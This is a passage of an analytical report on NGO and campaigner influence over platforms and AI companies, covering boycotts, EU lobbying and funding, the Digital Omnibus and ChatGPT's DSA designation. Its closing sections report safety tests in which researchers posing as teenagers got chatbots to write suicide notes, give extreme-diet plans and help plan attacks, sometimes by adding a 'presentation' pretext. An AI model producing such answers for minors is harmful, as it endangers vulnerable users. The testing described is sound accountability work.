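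The subscription figures support the same conclusion. QuitGPT claimed 2.5 million signatures, while ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users. In the newsletter article *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?*, Alberto imagines 10 million people leaving, 5 per cent of them paying subscribers. OpenAI would lose 500,000 subscribers and about $10 million a month, which over a year is 0.4 per cent of the roughly $30 billion it hoped to earn in 2026.

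Ordinary turnover is much larger. *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear* (Nordqvist, 2026) summarises a study of American card payments to four AI companies, which estimated that between 20 and 45 per cent of paying customers stay for a year. ChatGPT had around 35 million individual subscribers. If they all behaved like the American customers in the study, about 370,000 to 540,000 would leave in an average week, and OpenAI would have to replace them to keep its total steady. Alberto's hypothetical mass walkout would equal about a week of these ordinary losses.

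The same churn makes it hard to isolate the boycott's effect. ChatGPT's share of the American chatbot app market had already fallen from 69.1 to 45.3 per cent in the year before the Pentagon deal. Claude's paid subscriptions more than doubled in early 2026, but eMarketer's *Claude's paid subscriber surge reveals competitive shift in consumer AI* attributes this to new products and viral marketing as well as the dispute, and growth was steepest from late January, a month before the deal. In June, figures from the same data firm put the increase in Claude's paying customers since January at about 75 per cent, according to The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026). If the two figures measure the same thing, which they may not, some of the new customers had left by the summer. Nordqvist's summary also reports that switching increases around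 major model releases, so people who leave one chatbot in protest may return when it gets a better model.

Supporters of the QuitGPT boycott thought its strength was that users could easily switch to another service. Alberto quotes the historian Rutger Bregman, an early promoter, who argued that boycotts succeed when they have a clear target and people have good alternatives. Those conditions made QuitGPT easy to join but also easy to abandon, and they meant that OpenAI was already used to losing customers.

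The campaign's gains are also uncertain. The deal went ahead, and a ban on "intentional" surveillance leaves intent open to dispute. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the new wording a significant improvement but noted that it did not address autonomous weapons. The Intercept (2026) pointed out in March that OpenAI had not published the contract, so outsiders could not check that it contained the terms.

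*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes how the news site later sued for the military's AI contracts under freedom of information law and received heavily redacted papers. One document, which both sides appeared to have accepted on 6 February, before the boycott took off, included a clause asking for a version of the technology with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI said this was a draft and that it had rejected the clause. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the final contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. If a journalist with a lawsuit can't establish which version both sides signed, boycotters have little hope of knowing whether OpenAI has kept its word.

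Bits of Freedom could open Instagram to check whether Meta had obeyed the Dutch court. Campaigners have no similar way to check a promise about how an army uses software. The campaign reached the second step on the ladder, a new rule, but only the two parties to the contract can enforce it.

### Talking to the company

Consultation costs a company less than a boycott does. The participants in Correia de Carvalho and Griffin's study expected little from consultation. Organisers started the Facebook boycott partly because talking to the company had achieved nothing.

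Zuckerberg and his deputy Sheryl Sandberg met the organisers on 8 July 2020, a week into the boycott. Afterwards, the civil rights leaders called the meeting a failure and said that Facebook had expected "an A for attendance". The same day, the company published an 89-page audit of its civil rights record, led by Laura Murphy of the American Civil Liberties Union. The campaign later listed the unflattering audit among its successes. But Facebook had promised the audit long before the boycott, so the boycott can at most have made it harder to ignore.

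Facebook also had a more comfortable partner in the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM), which the World Federation of Advertisers set up in 2019 after a gunman livestreamed his attack on mosques in Christchurch. Its members included some of the world's largest advertisers along with Facebook, YouTube and Twitter. They agreed on categories of content that should carry no adverts, and the platforms reported on their performance every year. When Stop Hate for Profit published its demands, Facebook replied that it was already working with advertisers through GARM.

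Hill describes this as a shield. GARM's standards covered hate speech in general terms, alongside obscenity, piracy and spam, but left out the campaign's concern with racism and with support for people who are harassed. By meeting GARM's milder terms, Facebook could look responsible without conceding what the civil rights groups had asked for. A consultation can therefore weaken the groups outside it, even if everyone taking part is sincere.

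GARM had advantages that no NGO has, because its members were the platforms' paying customers. Even so, observers doubted that the platforms fully complied with its standards. The standards also rewarded platforms for removing too much. They rated informative sexual content as low-risk but ranked platforms by how effectively they took down violations, so a cautious company had reason to remove doubtful cases too. Civil society groups that relied on advertisers to clean up a platform had no say over which content it removed out of caution.

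GARM ended in 2024 because of a lawsuit. In 2023, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee had accused it of breaking competition law by coordinating advertisers against content they disliked. X, which had been losing advertisers since Elon Musk bought it, made the same argument when it sued GARM, the federation and several prominent members. Observers doubted that the case had much merit, but the federation suspended GARM before any court had ruled, presumably because fighting the case would have cost more than a voluntary scheme was worth to its members.

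The suit exposes a weakness that boycotts and consultations share. Small actors gain influence over a large company by agreeing to act together, but the company can attack that agreement as collusion. Groups that avoid litigation can still be sued. Advertising campaigns have continued on a smaller scale. The watchdog Check My Ads called the end of GARM a chance to start again, and the Conscious Advertising Network still asks advertisers to sign up to principles on subjects such as climate misinformation. In Britain, the network's critics have tried to have it removed from government consultations. A group with no legal right to take part depends on the government's willingness to keep including it despite such complaints.

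## Whether civil society's influence is growing

The evidence since the EU passed the DSA is mixed on whether NGOs' influence is growing. Mathews could reasonably claim in 1997 that it was, and people who hope NGOs will restrain the platforms often assume it still is. Groups have gained official roles and won some important cases. Over the same period, technology companies have spent far more on lobbying, and lawmakers have begun to loosen rules that the groups' cases depend on. Nobody can measure influence directly, so the best evidence is who gets meetings, who has money, and what happened to particular proposals.

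### Roundtables and cabinet meetings

Civil society's influence is growing most clearly through the formal roles that EU law provides, such as trusted flagger status, access to internal data and the right to bring collective suits. The European Commission also holds regular roundtables with civil society about the Digital Services Act. At the fourth, held online on 27 February 2026, officials described their recent enforcement work, including preliminary findings on TikTok's design and a new investigation into X's chatbot, Grok. According to CADE's *EU Commission holds fourth civil society roundtable on Digital Services Act implementation* (2026), the groups then described their work and the practical obstacles they face.

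Civil society groups had wanted more than an exchange of news with the European Commission. In April 2025, *EU Steps Up Civil Society Engagement On the Digital Services Act* (Jahangir, 2025) reported that most roundtables were ad hoc and that nobody outside the Commission knew how it chose participants. The Commission had just circulated a form, partly through LinkedIn, for groups to list their activities and upload their research, but a spokesperson said it had no plans to publish or analyse the answers. Asha Allen of the Center for Democracy and Technology's European office had noticed much more contact with the Commission but could not tell what it did with the groups' contributions. She wanted a standing body for regular exchanges. Later roundtables have been somewhat more regular, but Allen's question about what happens to the input is still fair.

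The roundtables concern the enforcement of an existing law. When officials draft new laws, business has far better access than NGOs. LobbyControl's *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026) cites a count by the news service Table.Media of meetings with commissioners' private offices. NGOs' share of these meetings fell from 22 per cent under Ursula von der Leyen's first Commission to 16 per cent under her second. In 2025 companies had 40 per cent of the meetings and business associations had 29 per cent.

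NGOs may have had more meetings despite their smaller share. Companies met the cabinets more often in 2025 than in any year since records began in 2014, and NGO meetings also increased if the total rose by more than 37.5 per cent. Even so, an official who has seven in ten meetings with business will hear much more about the cost of a rule than about the reasons for it.

The imbalance was even greater when the Commission prepared its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. It held five workshops on how the existing rules worked in practice. LobbyControl counted 138 participants, of which 114 were companies and nine were civil society organisations.

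### The American midterms

US civil society groups have no equivalent of the DSA's formal roles, and some that are worried about AI have turned to elections. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Transformer, 2026) judged that the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly in the November 2026 midterms, that groups campaigning for AI safety did well, and that strong AI legislation had become much more likely.

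That is a sign of growth, but election results are weak evidence of persuasion. Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins, so a group that backed winning candidates could have a good record without having changed any votes. Transformer itself saw little sign that AI had decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. A new law would also need President Trump's signature. So far the campaign has won public attention, the first step on the ladder, and gained some sympathetic lawmakers who could take it to the second.

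### Lobbying money and NGO budgets

Technology companies have quickly increased their lobbying in Brussels. The digital industry's annual spending on this lobbying rose from €97 million in 2021 to €113 million in 2023 and €151 million in 2025, according to Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (2025). The industry employed the equivalent of 890 full-time lobbyists in 2025, up from 699 in 2023, according to The Brussels Times' *Big tech lobby spending hits new record in Brussels claims report*.

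Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, the NGOs that compiled these figures, campaign against corporate lobbying, but they took the numbers from the companies' own entries in the EU's transparency register. Some entries in the register are too high and others too low, and for their 2026 ranking the two groups identified at least 16 that looked implausibly high. DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association among the ten biggest spenders, attributed its growth to the spread of digital technology into other industries and said European companies were worried about complex and fragmented rules.

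The NGO figures below come from EDRi's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), noyb's accounts for the same year and Bits of Freedom's *Supporters & finances*.

| Organisation | Amount | What it covers | Year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital industry as a whole | €151m | EU lobbying | 2025 | The Brussels Times |
| The 23 biggest tech spenders | €73m | EU lobbying | 2026 | LobbyControl |
| Meta | €10m or more | EU lobbying | 2026 | LobbyControl |
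| Amazon | €9m | EU lobbying | 2026 | LobbyControl |
| Apple | €8m | EU lobbying | 2026 | LobbyControl |
| Microsoft | €7m | EU lobbying | 2026 | LobbyControl |
| EDRi | €2.47m | All income | 2025 | EDRi |
| Bits of Freedom | €1.82m | All income | 2025 (provisional) | Bits of Freedom |
| noyb | €1.56m | All income | 2025 | noyb |

The three NGOs together had about €5.8 million to cover lawsuits, campaigns, salaries and rent. Meta declared at least 1.7 times as much for EU lobbying alone. EDRi's spending on advocacy, which is more comparable to lobbying, was €670,000, about a fifteenth of Meta's figure. Amazon's lobbying budget grew by €2 million in a year, more than noyb's entire income.

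Budgets are a poor guide to results in court, however. Bits of Freedom spent about €1.85 million on all its work in 2025 and won an order that Meta had fought. Money matters most in lobbying, because commissioners can choose whom to meet, while a judge has to hear both sides. The companies have also been spending more on lobbying.

### Who pays the NGOs

Foundations supplied 72 per cent of EDRi's income in 2025, and the five largest foundation grants made up about 39 per cent of the total. But the biggest single contributor was Vodafone Germany, which gave €250,000, a tenth of the budget. Companies provided 17 per cent, most of it from Vodafone, the browser maker Mozilla and the search engine DuckDuckGo. Individual donors gave 2 per cent.

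Some of these companies have commercial reasons to want the largest platforms restrained. DuckDuckGo competes with Google, so it is in much the same position as the car rental firms that Ayres and Braithwaite thought would make good watchdogs over car makers. Such donors are useful allies against Google, but EDRi also campaigns on privacy rules that bind telecoms companies, where Vodafone's interests may differ. The published list at least lets outsiders look for signs of influence.

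Bits of Freedom is becoming more dependent on foundations. They provided 59 per cent of its income in 2025, and it expects them to provide 64 per cent in 2026, plus most of a further 12 per cent for specific projects. Company donations fell by almost half, to €57,000, after it lost a major corporate donor. It has budgeted for a deficit in 2026, with spending of about €2.7 million and income of €2.45 million. It also plans to build larger reserves, because political uncertainty affects its funders.

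noyb is financed very differently. Members' fees and donations from individuals and small businesses made up about three-quarters of its income. Its example shows that a group can largely escape the dependence that worries Siapera and Farries, and it may be no accident that noyb specialises in complaints with a named company and a visible result. Bits of Freedom credits its lawsuit against Meta with part of a net gain of 355 regular donors. The gain was worth little in cash, though, since its income from individuals rose by only 2 per cent.

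Smaller groups seem to be having a harder time. EDRi reports significant funding shortfalls across the field. In 2025 it passed on more than €200,000 to its members and close partners, up from €85,300 the year before, and part of this was emergency money for running costs. La Quadrature du Net, whose complaint started the Amazon case, was one of six groups that received grants to strengthen their organisations. The Digital Freedom Fund's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) records more than €800,000 in grants to 24 projects pursuing legal action on digital rights, an average of about €33,000 each. That would help to prepare a case but would not sustain one for years.

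### How monitoring groups work

Budgets reveal little about the daily work of a small group's staff. Between October 2024 and January 2025, Steffen and Mihaljević interviewed 15 people from 12 German organisations that monitor far-right and other anti-democratic activity online (*Ctrl-F-Resist*, 2026).

Most of the work was manual. Staff followed Telegram channels, repeated the same searches, and saved what they found as screenshots. One interviewee said that a long comment thread could take a hundred screenshots. Video and audio were harder because recordings can't be searched for a word until they are transcribed, so someone had to sit through hours of livestreams. Only two participants had their own software for copying posts in bulk. Others had lost access to data from Meta and X or could no longer afford it.

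The law caused problems too. One participant said the groups work "like journalists, but are not journalists". They must keep evidence in case someone they have named sues them, but data protection law limits what they may store about that person. Some organisations had cut back or stopped their monitoring for this reason. The GDPR, which is the basis of noyb's largest wins against Meta, also hampers groups that gather evidence about what happens on the platforms.

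Steffen and Mihaljević describe a "manual labor trap" in which short-term grants leave no money for better tools, and staff spend so much time on screenshots that they have none left to develop those tools themselves. Because groups compete for the same grants, each also has a reason to stress how it differs from the others when they could be sharing software. Automation would help with transcription and search, but many participants distrusted software that classifies posts because a wrong label could damage their credibility or fail in court.

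The study covers one country, and the researchers found participants through an NGO they work with. It cannot show that conditions are getting worse, except on access to data, where participants described specific losses. But it suggests that the number of groups involved in oversight is a misleading measure of growth in civil society's influence. A dozen organisations taking screenshots of the same channels add less to outsiders' knowledge than one organisation with a good archive that the others can search.

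### Retaliation

Groups that criticise platforms have also attracted powerful opponents. In December 2025 the US State Department banned five Europeans from travelling to the United States. One was Clare Melford, head of the Global Disinformation Index, a non-profit that rates disinformation risk for advertisers and platforms. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, called those targeted "radical activists" and repeated the claim that there is a censorship industry. In February 2026 a House Judiciary Committee report described Bits of Freedom and others as "censorous NGOs", according to EDRi's *Chat Control is in the final stretch*. The Dutch group had won its order against Meta four months earlier.

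The bans were part of a wider immigration policy that exposed foreign researchers, campaigners, fact-checkers and platform safety staff to visa refusals, detention and deportation because of their work. Two American legal organisations, the Knight First Amendment Institute and Protect Democracy, challenged the policy on behalf of the Coalition for Independent Technology Research. In July 2026 a federal judge, James Boasberg, stayed the policy, so the government cannot enforce it while the case continues. GDI (2026), the index's own account, describes the ruling as finding that the First Amendment protects this kind of research.

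The bans are partly a sign of the groups' influence, since governments rarely bother to punish groups without any, but officials who campaign against a "censorship industry" also have a reason to exaggerate its power. Either way, the bans make the groups' work harder. Many of the companies they study have their headquarters in the United States, as do some of their main funders, including the Ford and MacArthur foundations. Researchers who might be detained at the airport have good reason to turn down meetings there, and a court stay that lasts only as long as the lawsuit may not be enough to reassure them.

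Conditions are harsher in much of the world. CIVICUS's *From Platforms to Commons* (2025) cites the organisation's own monitoring, which found that 3 per cent of people live in countries where civil society is fully open and more than 80 per cent in countries where governments obstruct, repress or shut it down. The report also says that unannounced changes to the platforms' algorithms in 2024 suddenly cut the reach of many civic groups, especially in poorer countries. Groups there can lose much of their audience without any government action against them, and most have no regulator to complain to.

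### The Digital Omnibus as a test

The Digital Omnibus, which the European Commission published in November 2025, is the best recent test of civil society's influence over legislation, because civil society was unusually united and put its demands on record. One part of the package amends the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, and is now law. The other amends the GDPR and the EU's electronic privacy rules, and is still under negotiation.

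The opposition was large by the standards of digital policy. noyb and 126 other organisations sent the Commission two open letters, and noyb followed them with a 70-page analysis with suggestions for lawmakers. EDRi joined almost 500 groups, including labour rights and environmental groups, in a campaign against the Commission's whole deregulation agenda. On the day of publication, campaigners put up billboards across Brussels.

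EDRi asked lawmakers to reject the Commission's proposed changes to the AI Act entirely, or at least to keep a duty in Article 49(2). The Act imposes its strictest rules on systems used in areas such as safety and fundamental rights, but lets a provider exempt its own system by deciding that it is not high-risk. The provider must then register the system in a public EU database, so that outsiders can see who has claimed the exemption. The Commission proposed deleting this duty. EDRi's *AI Omnibus* describes a joint letter from 60 civil society organisations, public authorities and individuals who wanted to keep it.

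Civil society groups partly won their smaller request, as the registration duty survived in a weaker form. In *The AI Omnibus*, AlgorithmWatch counts the proposal to delete it among the Commission's worst ideas. The groups' main request, that Parliament reject the changes, failed. European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) records 423 votes for the changes, 57 against and 174 abstentions, so fewer than one in ten of the members who took part voted as EDRi had asked. The Council, which represents the member states, gave its final approval later in June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The final law also bans tools that generate sexual images of people without their consent. In *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), EDRi warns policymakers against presenting limited damage control as a victory.

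Member states agreed their position on the data protection part on 21 October 2026 and announced it in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and the two will then negotiate. The data protection details below come from Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), and the new AI Act dates come from The Brussels Times' *EU pushes back start date for high-risk AI rules in surprise deal*.

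| The Commission's proposal | What civil society groups wanted | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Postpone the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems | Reject the AI changes | Adopted. The rules start in December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products |
| Delete the duty to register systems that providers classify as not high-risk | Keep the duty | Kept, but weaker |
| Narrow the GDPR's definition of personal data | Leave the GDPR's protections intact | Member states would keep the definition and add rules on pseudonymised data, in which a code replaces a person's name |
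| Let companies train AI on personal data on the basis of their "legitimate interest" | Leave the GDPR's protections intact | Member states agree, and would keep users' right to object |
| Let users accept or refuse tracking once, for example in their browser | Adopt it | Member states reject it and would allow more cookies without consent |

The groups' most valuable success so far is on the definition of personal data, because the GDPR protects only data that falls within it. Business evidently saw this as a loss. The Swedish employers' confederation, Svenskt Näringsliv, complained in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* that the Council was backing away from simplifying the rules. But the groups were not solely responsible, since several governments had their own objections. Germany, which voted against the Council's position along with Austria and Estonia, had wanted a study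 of the likely effects first.

The browser setting in the last row of the table is better evidence of the balance of power, because civil society groups lost even with the Commission on their side. It was the only proposal in the package that they welcomed, and it would have spared users most cookie banners. France and Germany opposed it because of the possible harm to European businesses, and the other member states dropped it.

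*Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* (Stan, 2026) reports that companies find the changes too slow, while digital rights groups think they go too far. According to LobbyControl, Meta wants a complete overhaul of the EU's digital laws and says the package falls well short of that. Complaints from both sides don't necessarily mean the compromise is fair, because the digital rights groups were defending a law they already had, and even complete success would only have preserved it. Apart from the ban on sexual images, every result so far leaves them with the old rule or a weaker one.

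### From lawmaking to enforcement

Civil society's influence on new EU legislation has probably shrunk since von der Leyen's second Commission term began, but its influence on how authorities apply existing law has grown, most visibly in the Netherlands. Much of this influence concerns governments' own use of AI. In December 2025 the Greek data protection authority ruled that a €4 million police system for facial recognition and fingerprint checks was unlawful, five years after the NGO Homo Digitalis filed a complaint. La Quadrature du Net won a case in Grenoble over a French town's software for searching surveillance footage.

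A Croatian case shows how a government can exclude NGOs that have no right to take part in its decisions. The NGO Politiscope asked to join the government working groups writing the AI Act into national law. The ombudsperson, the data protection authority and even industry representatives supported including civil society, but the government refused Politiscope's repeated requests, and the NGO had no way to force it to agree. In the same year, Politiscope had more success with a public campaign over personal data that the city of Zagreb had published, because the data protection authority had the power to order the data's removal and used it.

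Civil society groups have had some success in influencing guidelines, which fall somewhere between lawmaking and enforcement. EDRi says the Commission largely adopted its recommendations in the 2025 guidelines on AI practices that the AI Act bans, including a narrower reading of the national security exception. This is EDRi's own assessment, but readers can check the change to the exception in the text.

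Enforcement has also come under political pressure. In March 2026, according to LobbyControl, von der Leyen intervened to postpone a €1 billion fine on Google under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest platforms, reportedly to avoid American retaliation. A new regulation on how data protection authorities handle cross-border complaints will apply from April 2027. noyb and others persuaded lawmakers to add some basic rights for complainants, but noyb expects the procedure overall to become more complex and perhaps no faster.

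The groups are responding by relying more on courts, which cannot refuse a valid case because it is politically awkward. For noyb this means collective suits, which it calls a challenge "on an organisational, technical and resource level", and an organisation of its size can probably manage only a few at a time. On present evidence, civil society's influence has shifted towards enforcement more than it has grown, and it now depends heavily on laws that the EU passed when the Commission and Parliament were more sympathetic. The data protection changes could weaken that position by removing some of the grounds on which these groups sue.

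## Whether the same methods reach chatbots and AI agents

Campaigners developed most of their methods on social media feeds. Bits of Freedom challenged a menu that every Dutch Instagram user could open, and trusted flaggers report posts that anyone with the link can read. A chatbot writes a separate answer for each person, and an AI agent also acts for the user, for example by sending an email or placing an order. Tests with invented users still work on chatbots, as do complaints under consumer and data protection law, but flagging works badly because it relies on public posts.

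### An answer that only one person sees

A feed is a selection of posts that other people wrote. Each post has a web address, so a researcher can collect it, a flagger can report it and a court can order the company to take it down. A chatbot's answer usually exists only in one person's account, so nobody else outside the company can read it unless that person shares it.

| | Feed | Chatbot | Agent |
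|---|---|---|---|
| What the user gets | Other people's posts, in an order the company chose | New text for that user | Actions on the user's behalf |
| Who else can see it | Usually anyone who opens the post | Only the company, unless the user shares it | The company, and whoever receives the email or the order |
| Who is responsible for it | Mainly the person who posted it | The company, whose model wrote it | Open to dispute between the company and the user |
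| What a complaint can point to | A post with an address | A saved conversation | A receipt or an email, and a log if the company keeps one |

A chatbot's answers to the same question also vary. If it gives a dangerous answer 2 per cent of the time (an invented figure), a tester who asks 20 times has about a one in three chance of seeing the fault, and would have to ask 149 times to have a 95 per cent chance. The fault still matters, because if 150,000 people ask the question in a month, about 3,000 will get the dangerous answer. Bits of Freedom could show the judge a menu, but a group complaining about a chatbot usually has to show how often the fault occurs.

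The product may change before the group has finished measuring the rate. In August 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that campaigns against online hate and misinformation, published a test of ChatGPT that had used GPT-4o. When it ran the smaller test described in *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, in mid-September, ChatGPT was already using GPT-5. A company can respond to almost any finding by saying, sometimes correctly, that it concerns an old version.

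Campaigners who sue over a harmful chatbot answer have a clearer defendant than those who sue over a harmful social media post. Platform law generally protects companies from liability for material their users upload, a principle called safe harbour. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, argues that putting ChatGPT in the same legal category as social networks would have implied that its answers were other people's content. But OpenAI can't easily attribute a sentence its own model wrote to someone else.

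But laws written for services that host other people's content are awkward to apply to a chatbot, which generates its own. Joan Barata, a visiting law professor, told Tech Policy Press in October 2025 that ChatGPT did not seem to fit any of the DSA's three main categories, which cover services that transmit, temporarily store or host information. He also noted that companies build some of a chatbot's content policies into the software without formulating them as rules. The out-of-court dispute bodies judge platforms mainly by their published rules, so they would have less basis for judging chatbots.

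### Why the Commission called ChatGPT a search engine

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission placed ChatGPT in the DSA's strictest tier, the first AI chatbot to be put there. It classed the service as a very large online search engine, based on user numbers that OpenAI had reported. *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives these as 159 million a month in the EU over the six months to March 2026, about three and a half times the threshold. According to Agence Europe, OpenAI had reported 120 million in October 2025.

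The DSA defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites, and that returns results "in any format". According to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*, the Commission reasoned that ChatGPT is a "hybrid service" that meets this definition because it responds to prompts partly by searching the web. Olaizola Rosenblat notes that OpenAI did not contest this description.

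It is still unclear how much of ChatGPT the decision covers. According to Stan, who draws on reporting by Politico, the DSA now covers the parts of the service that retrieve information but may not cover most of the conversation. If a user asks for the names of the candidates in a local election, the DSA should apply. If the user then discusses whom to vote for and ChatGPT gets something wrong, the DSA may not apply.

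Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, think the law could reach beyond search to ChatGPT's chat function. They accept that only a fraction of ChatGPT's users search with it, and that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network, not its private messages. But OpenAI must also assess the risks of "related systems", and they think the chat function may count as one. They work for AWO, a Brussels agency that advises organisations on technology policy, and had explored ways to designate ChatGPT three years earlier, so they are hardly neutral. Their reading is still plausible, because ChatGPT's software determines when to search the web. If the law covered only search, a single conversation could move in and out of its scope from one answer to the next.

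NGOs cannot settle the question, because only the Commission can enforce the duty to assess systemic risks. They can argue for the broad reading while officials are undecided, and they have some access to those officials. CCDH's *Regulating ChatGPT Under the DSA* (2026) lists representatives of the Commission's DSA unit among the speakers at a webinar CCDH held two weeks after the decision. Until the question is settled, a group that tests chatbots' answers about elections would be wise to record which answers included links to websites.

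The rules also depend on where a company puts its chatbot. A Commission source told Agence Europe that the conclusion would have been different for a chatbot built into a social network, as Grok is on X. A separate companion app with a few million EU users stays outside the strictest tier, even if parents are worried about it. Lena-Maria Böswald of the German think tank Interface still expected the decision to influence what regulators demand of every large generative AI system in the EU, according to The Straits Times' *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026).

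Sources disagree about when the new duties begin. The European Commission's announcement, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, gives the companies four months from notification, "i.e. by January 2027". PPC Land (2026) puts the deadline at the end of December, and Stanciuc puts it at the end of November. The end of December is four months after the decision on 31 August, but the deadline would fall in January if the formal notice reached OpenAI a few days later. The end of November is only three months after the decision, so that date is probably a mistake.

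### What groups can ask of OpenAI

From then on, nonprofits can use the DSA's rule on public data to request whatever is publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface. The rule covers a vast number of posts on X, but it may yield very little on ChatGPT because the conversations are private.

The rule on internal data is more promising in principle. Vetted researchers could ask how ChatGPT selects its sources, or what OpenAI's own experiments found. Vermeulen and Lemoine say that AlgorithmWatch is already using the rule to study whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites. But regulators had approved no applications under the rule by mid-September, so AlgorithmWatch was presumably still waiting. Requests for chatbot conversations are likely to be even harder, since people tell chatbots about their illnesses and marriages, and companies will often have valid privacy reasons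 to refuse.

Advertising may be where outside groups gain most. On 24 August OpenAI began showing adverts beneath ChatGPT's answers in 31 markets, to people on the free and low-cost Go plans. The topic of the conversation influences which adverts appear. OpenAI must now publish a searchable record of these adverts. Advertisers supply what OpenAI calls "context hints", which describe the conversations they want to appear beside. Olaizola Rosenblat argues that OpenAI should publish the hints for each advert, since they would show whether a company can ask to appear next to someone describing health symptoms. She expects OpenAI to object because the law refers to adverts aimed at groups of people, and a hint describes a conversation. If OpenAI published the hints, an NGO could study the targeting without reading anyone's chats.

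The DSA also entitles users to a version of a recommender system that does not rely on profiling. Olaizola Rosenblat thinks ChatGPT's memory, which carries details from one conversation into the next, should count as profiling. A user who switches memory off and opens a temporary chat might then have the option the law requires. But within that chat the user may still mention a job, an illness or a political view, and ChatGPT will use it in later answers. A chatbot that ignored what someone said a minute ago would probably not be of much use.

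This rule is the closest to the one behind the Dutch order against Meta. If ChatGPT quietly turned memory back on after a user switched it off, a group could make much the same complaint as Bits of Freedom. But a judge would first have to decide whether the rule applies to a service that returns a paragraph instead of a ranked list.

Data protection law should be easier to apply, because it covers personal data in any kind of service. The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate, so someone whom a chatbot falsely accuses of a crime has grounds to complain. Correcting the error is harder than in a database, because no single entry in a language model holds the false claim, and the company may only be able to block answers that mention the person's name. The GDPR change that member states approved in October would weaken complaints about AI training if it became law, but not necessarily complaints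 about false answers.

### Reporting a bad answer

CCDH tested whether users can report a chatbot's answers the way they report posts. On 16 September 2025, its researchers opened an account for "Mimi", a fictional 13-year-old girl in Dublin, and held two conversations with ChatGPT, one about suicide and self-harm and the other about eating disorders. When the chatbot hesitated, they sometimes added that the material was for a presentation. ChatGPT wrote fictional suicide notes and a five-day plan for eating about 500 calories a day.

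The next day the researchers reported the 20 worst answers one by one through OpenAI's form for EU users, then watched Mimi's inbox for two weeks. OpenAI replied once, without saying which report it was answering or what it would do about it.

The test was small, with one account and 20 reports, and is more than a year old. OpenAI may also have acted on some of the reports without replying. But even a prompt reply would have achieved little because, unlike taking down a post, deleting an answer from Mimi's account protects nobody else. The useful remedy is to change the model or the filters around it, which a form for reporting single answers doesn't oblige the company to do.

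Trusted flaggers must say in their notices where the illegal content is, but they cannot see other people's conversations. Much of what worried CCDH was also probably legal, because describing an extreme diet is not usually a crime.

### Testing with invented teenagers

Campaigners have had more success with test accounts, which need no cooperation from the company. For *Fake Friend*, the larger 2025 study, CCDH posed as teenagers, sent ChatGPT 20 predetermined prompts for each case study and collected 1,200 responses. It judged 638 of them (53 per cent) harmful, according to Education Week (2025). Almost half of the harmful responses led to a follow-up message that encouraged more of the same behaviour.

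Researchers can account for variation in a chatbot's answers by repeating a question many times, and can test the excuse that a fault is unavoidable by asking several chatbots the same question. Between November and December 2025, CCDH and the broadcaster CNN posed as 13-year-old boys planning school shootings, bombings and political assassinations, and put 18 scenarios to ten popular chatbots. Eight were willing to help, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. Snapchat's My AI and Anthropic's Claude refused most of the time, and only Claude reliably discouraged the supposed attackers. ASIS International's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* reports that DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, ended a conversation about long-range rifles with "Happy (and safe) shooting!"

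This test named the companies, as the Gender Shades audit of face software did, and showed that one of them had largely solved the problem. The others may well follow, since they lose little by refusing to help plan a massacre. It is harder to get companies to reduce emotional attachment to chatbots, because some of their most devoted customers like one that behaves as a friend, as OpenAI found when it replaced GPT-4o.

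The most careful of these tests comes from the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the American children's advocacy group Common Sense Media. It ran a full set of prompts on ChatGPT in July and early August 2026, before OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens, a set of settings and safeguards for users aged 13 to 17. The institute then ran the same prompts on the same kinds of accounts, after confirming that OpenAI had enrolled them. The two rounds used more than 4,000 prompts. The testers could also judge ChatGPT against OpenAI's own published rules for users under 18, for example that it should not suggest it has personal feelings for them.

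The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* rated the product an "unacceptable risk" and asked OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT for now. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual roleplay, but after the launch it failed to direct teenagers to outside help in more than one in four cases where testers thought it should have. When testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, the parent received no alert. Only accounts with weeks of such conversations triggered alerts. Accounts registered to adults never switched to the teenage version, even after the user claimed to be 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it.

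OpenAI rejected the findings, according to *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026). It said that much of the alert testing took place before the accounts had finished linking, which can take several hours, and that its age prediction can need up to two weeks. It also said that its own, larger-scale data showed an increase in hotline messages displayed to users under 18.

Testers should be able to settle the dispute over alerts easily by linking new accounts, waiting a day and trying again. A new account would send no alerts under either the institute's explanation or OpenAI's, but if alerts arrive after the wait, OpenAI is right. Parents might still want to know that the protection does not start immediately.

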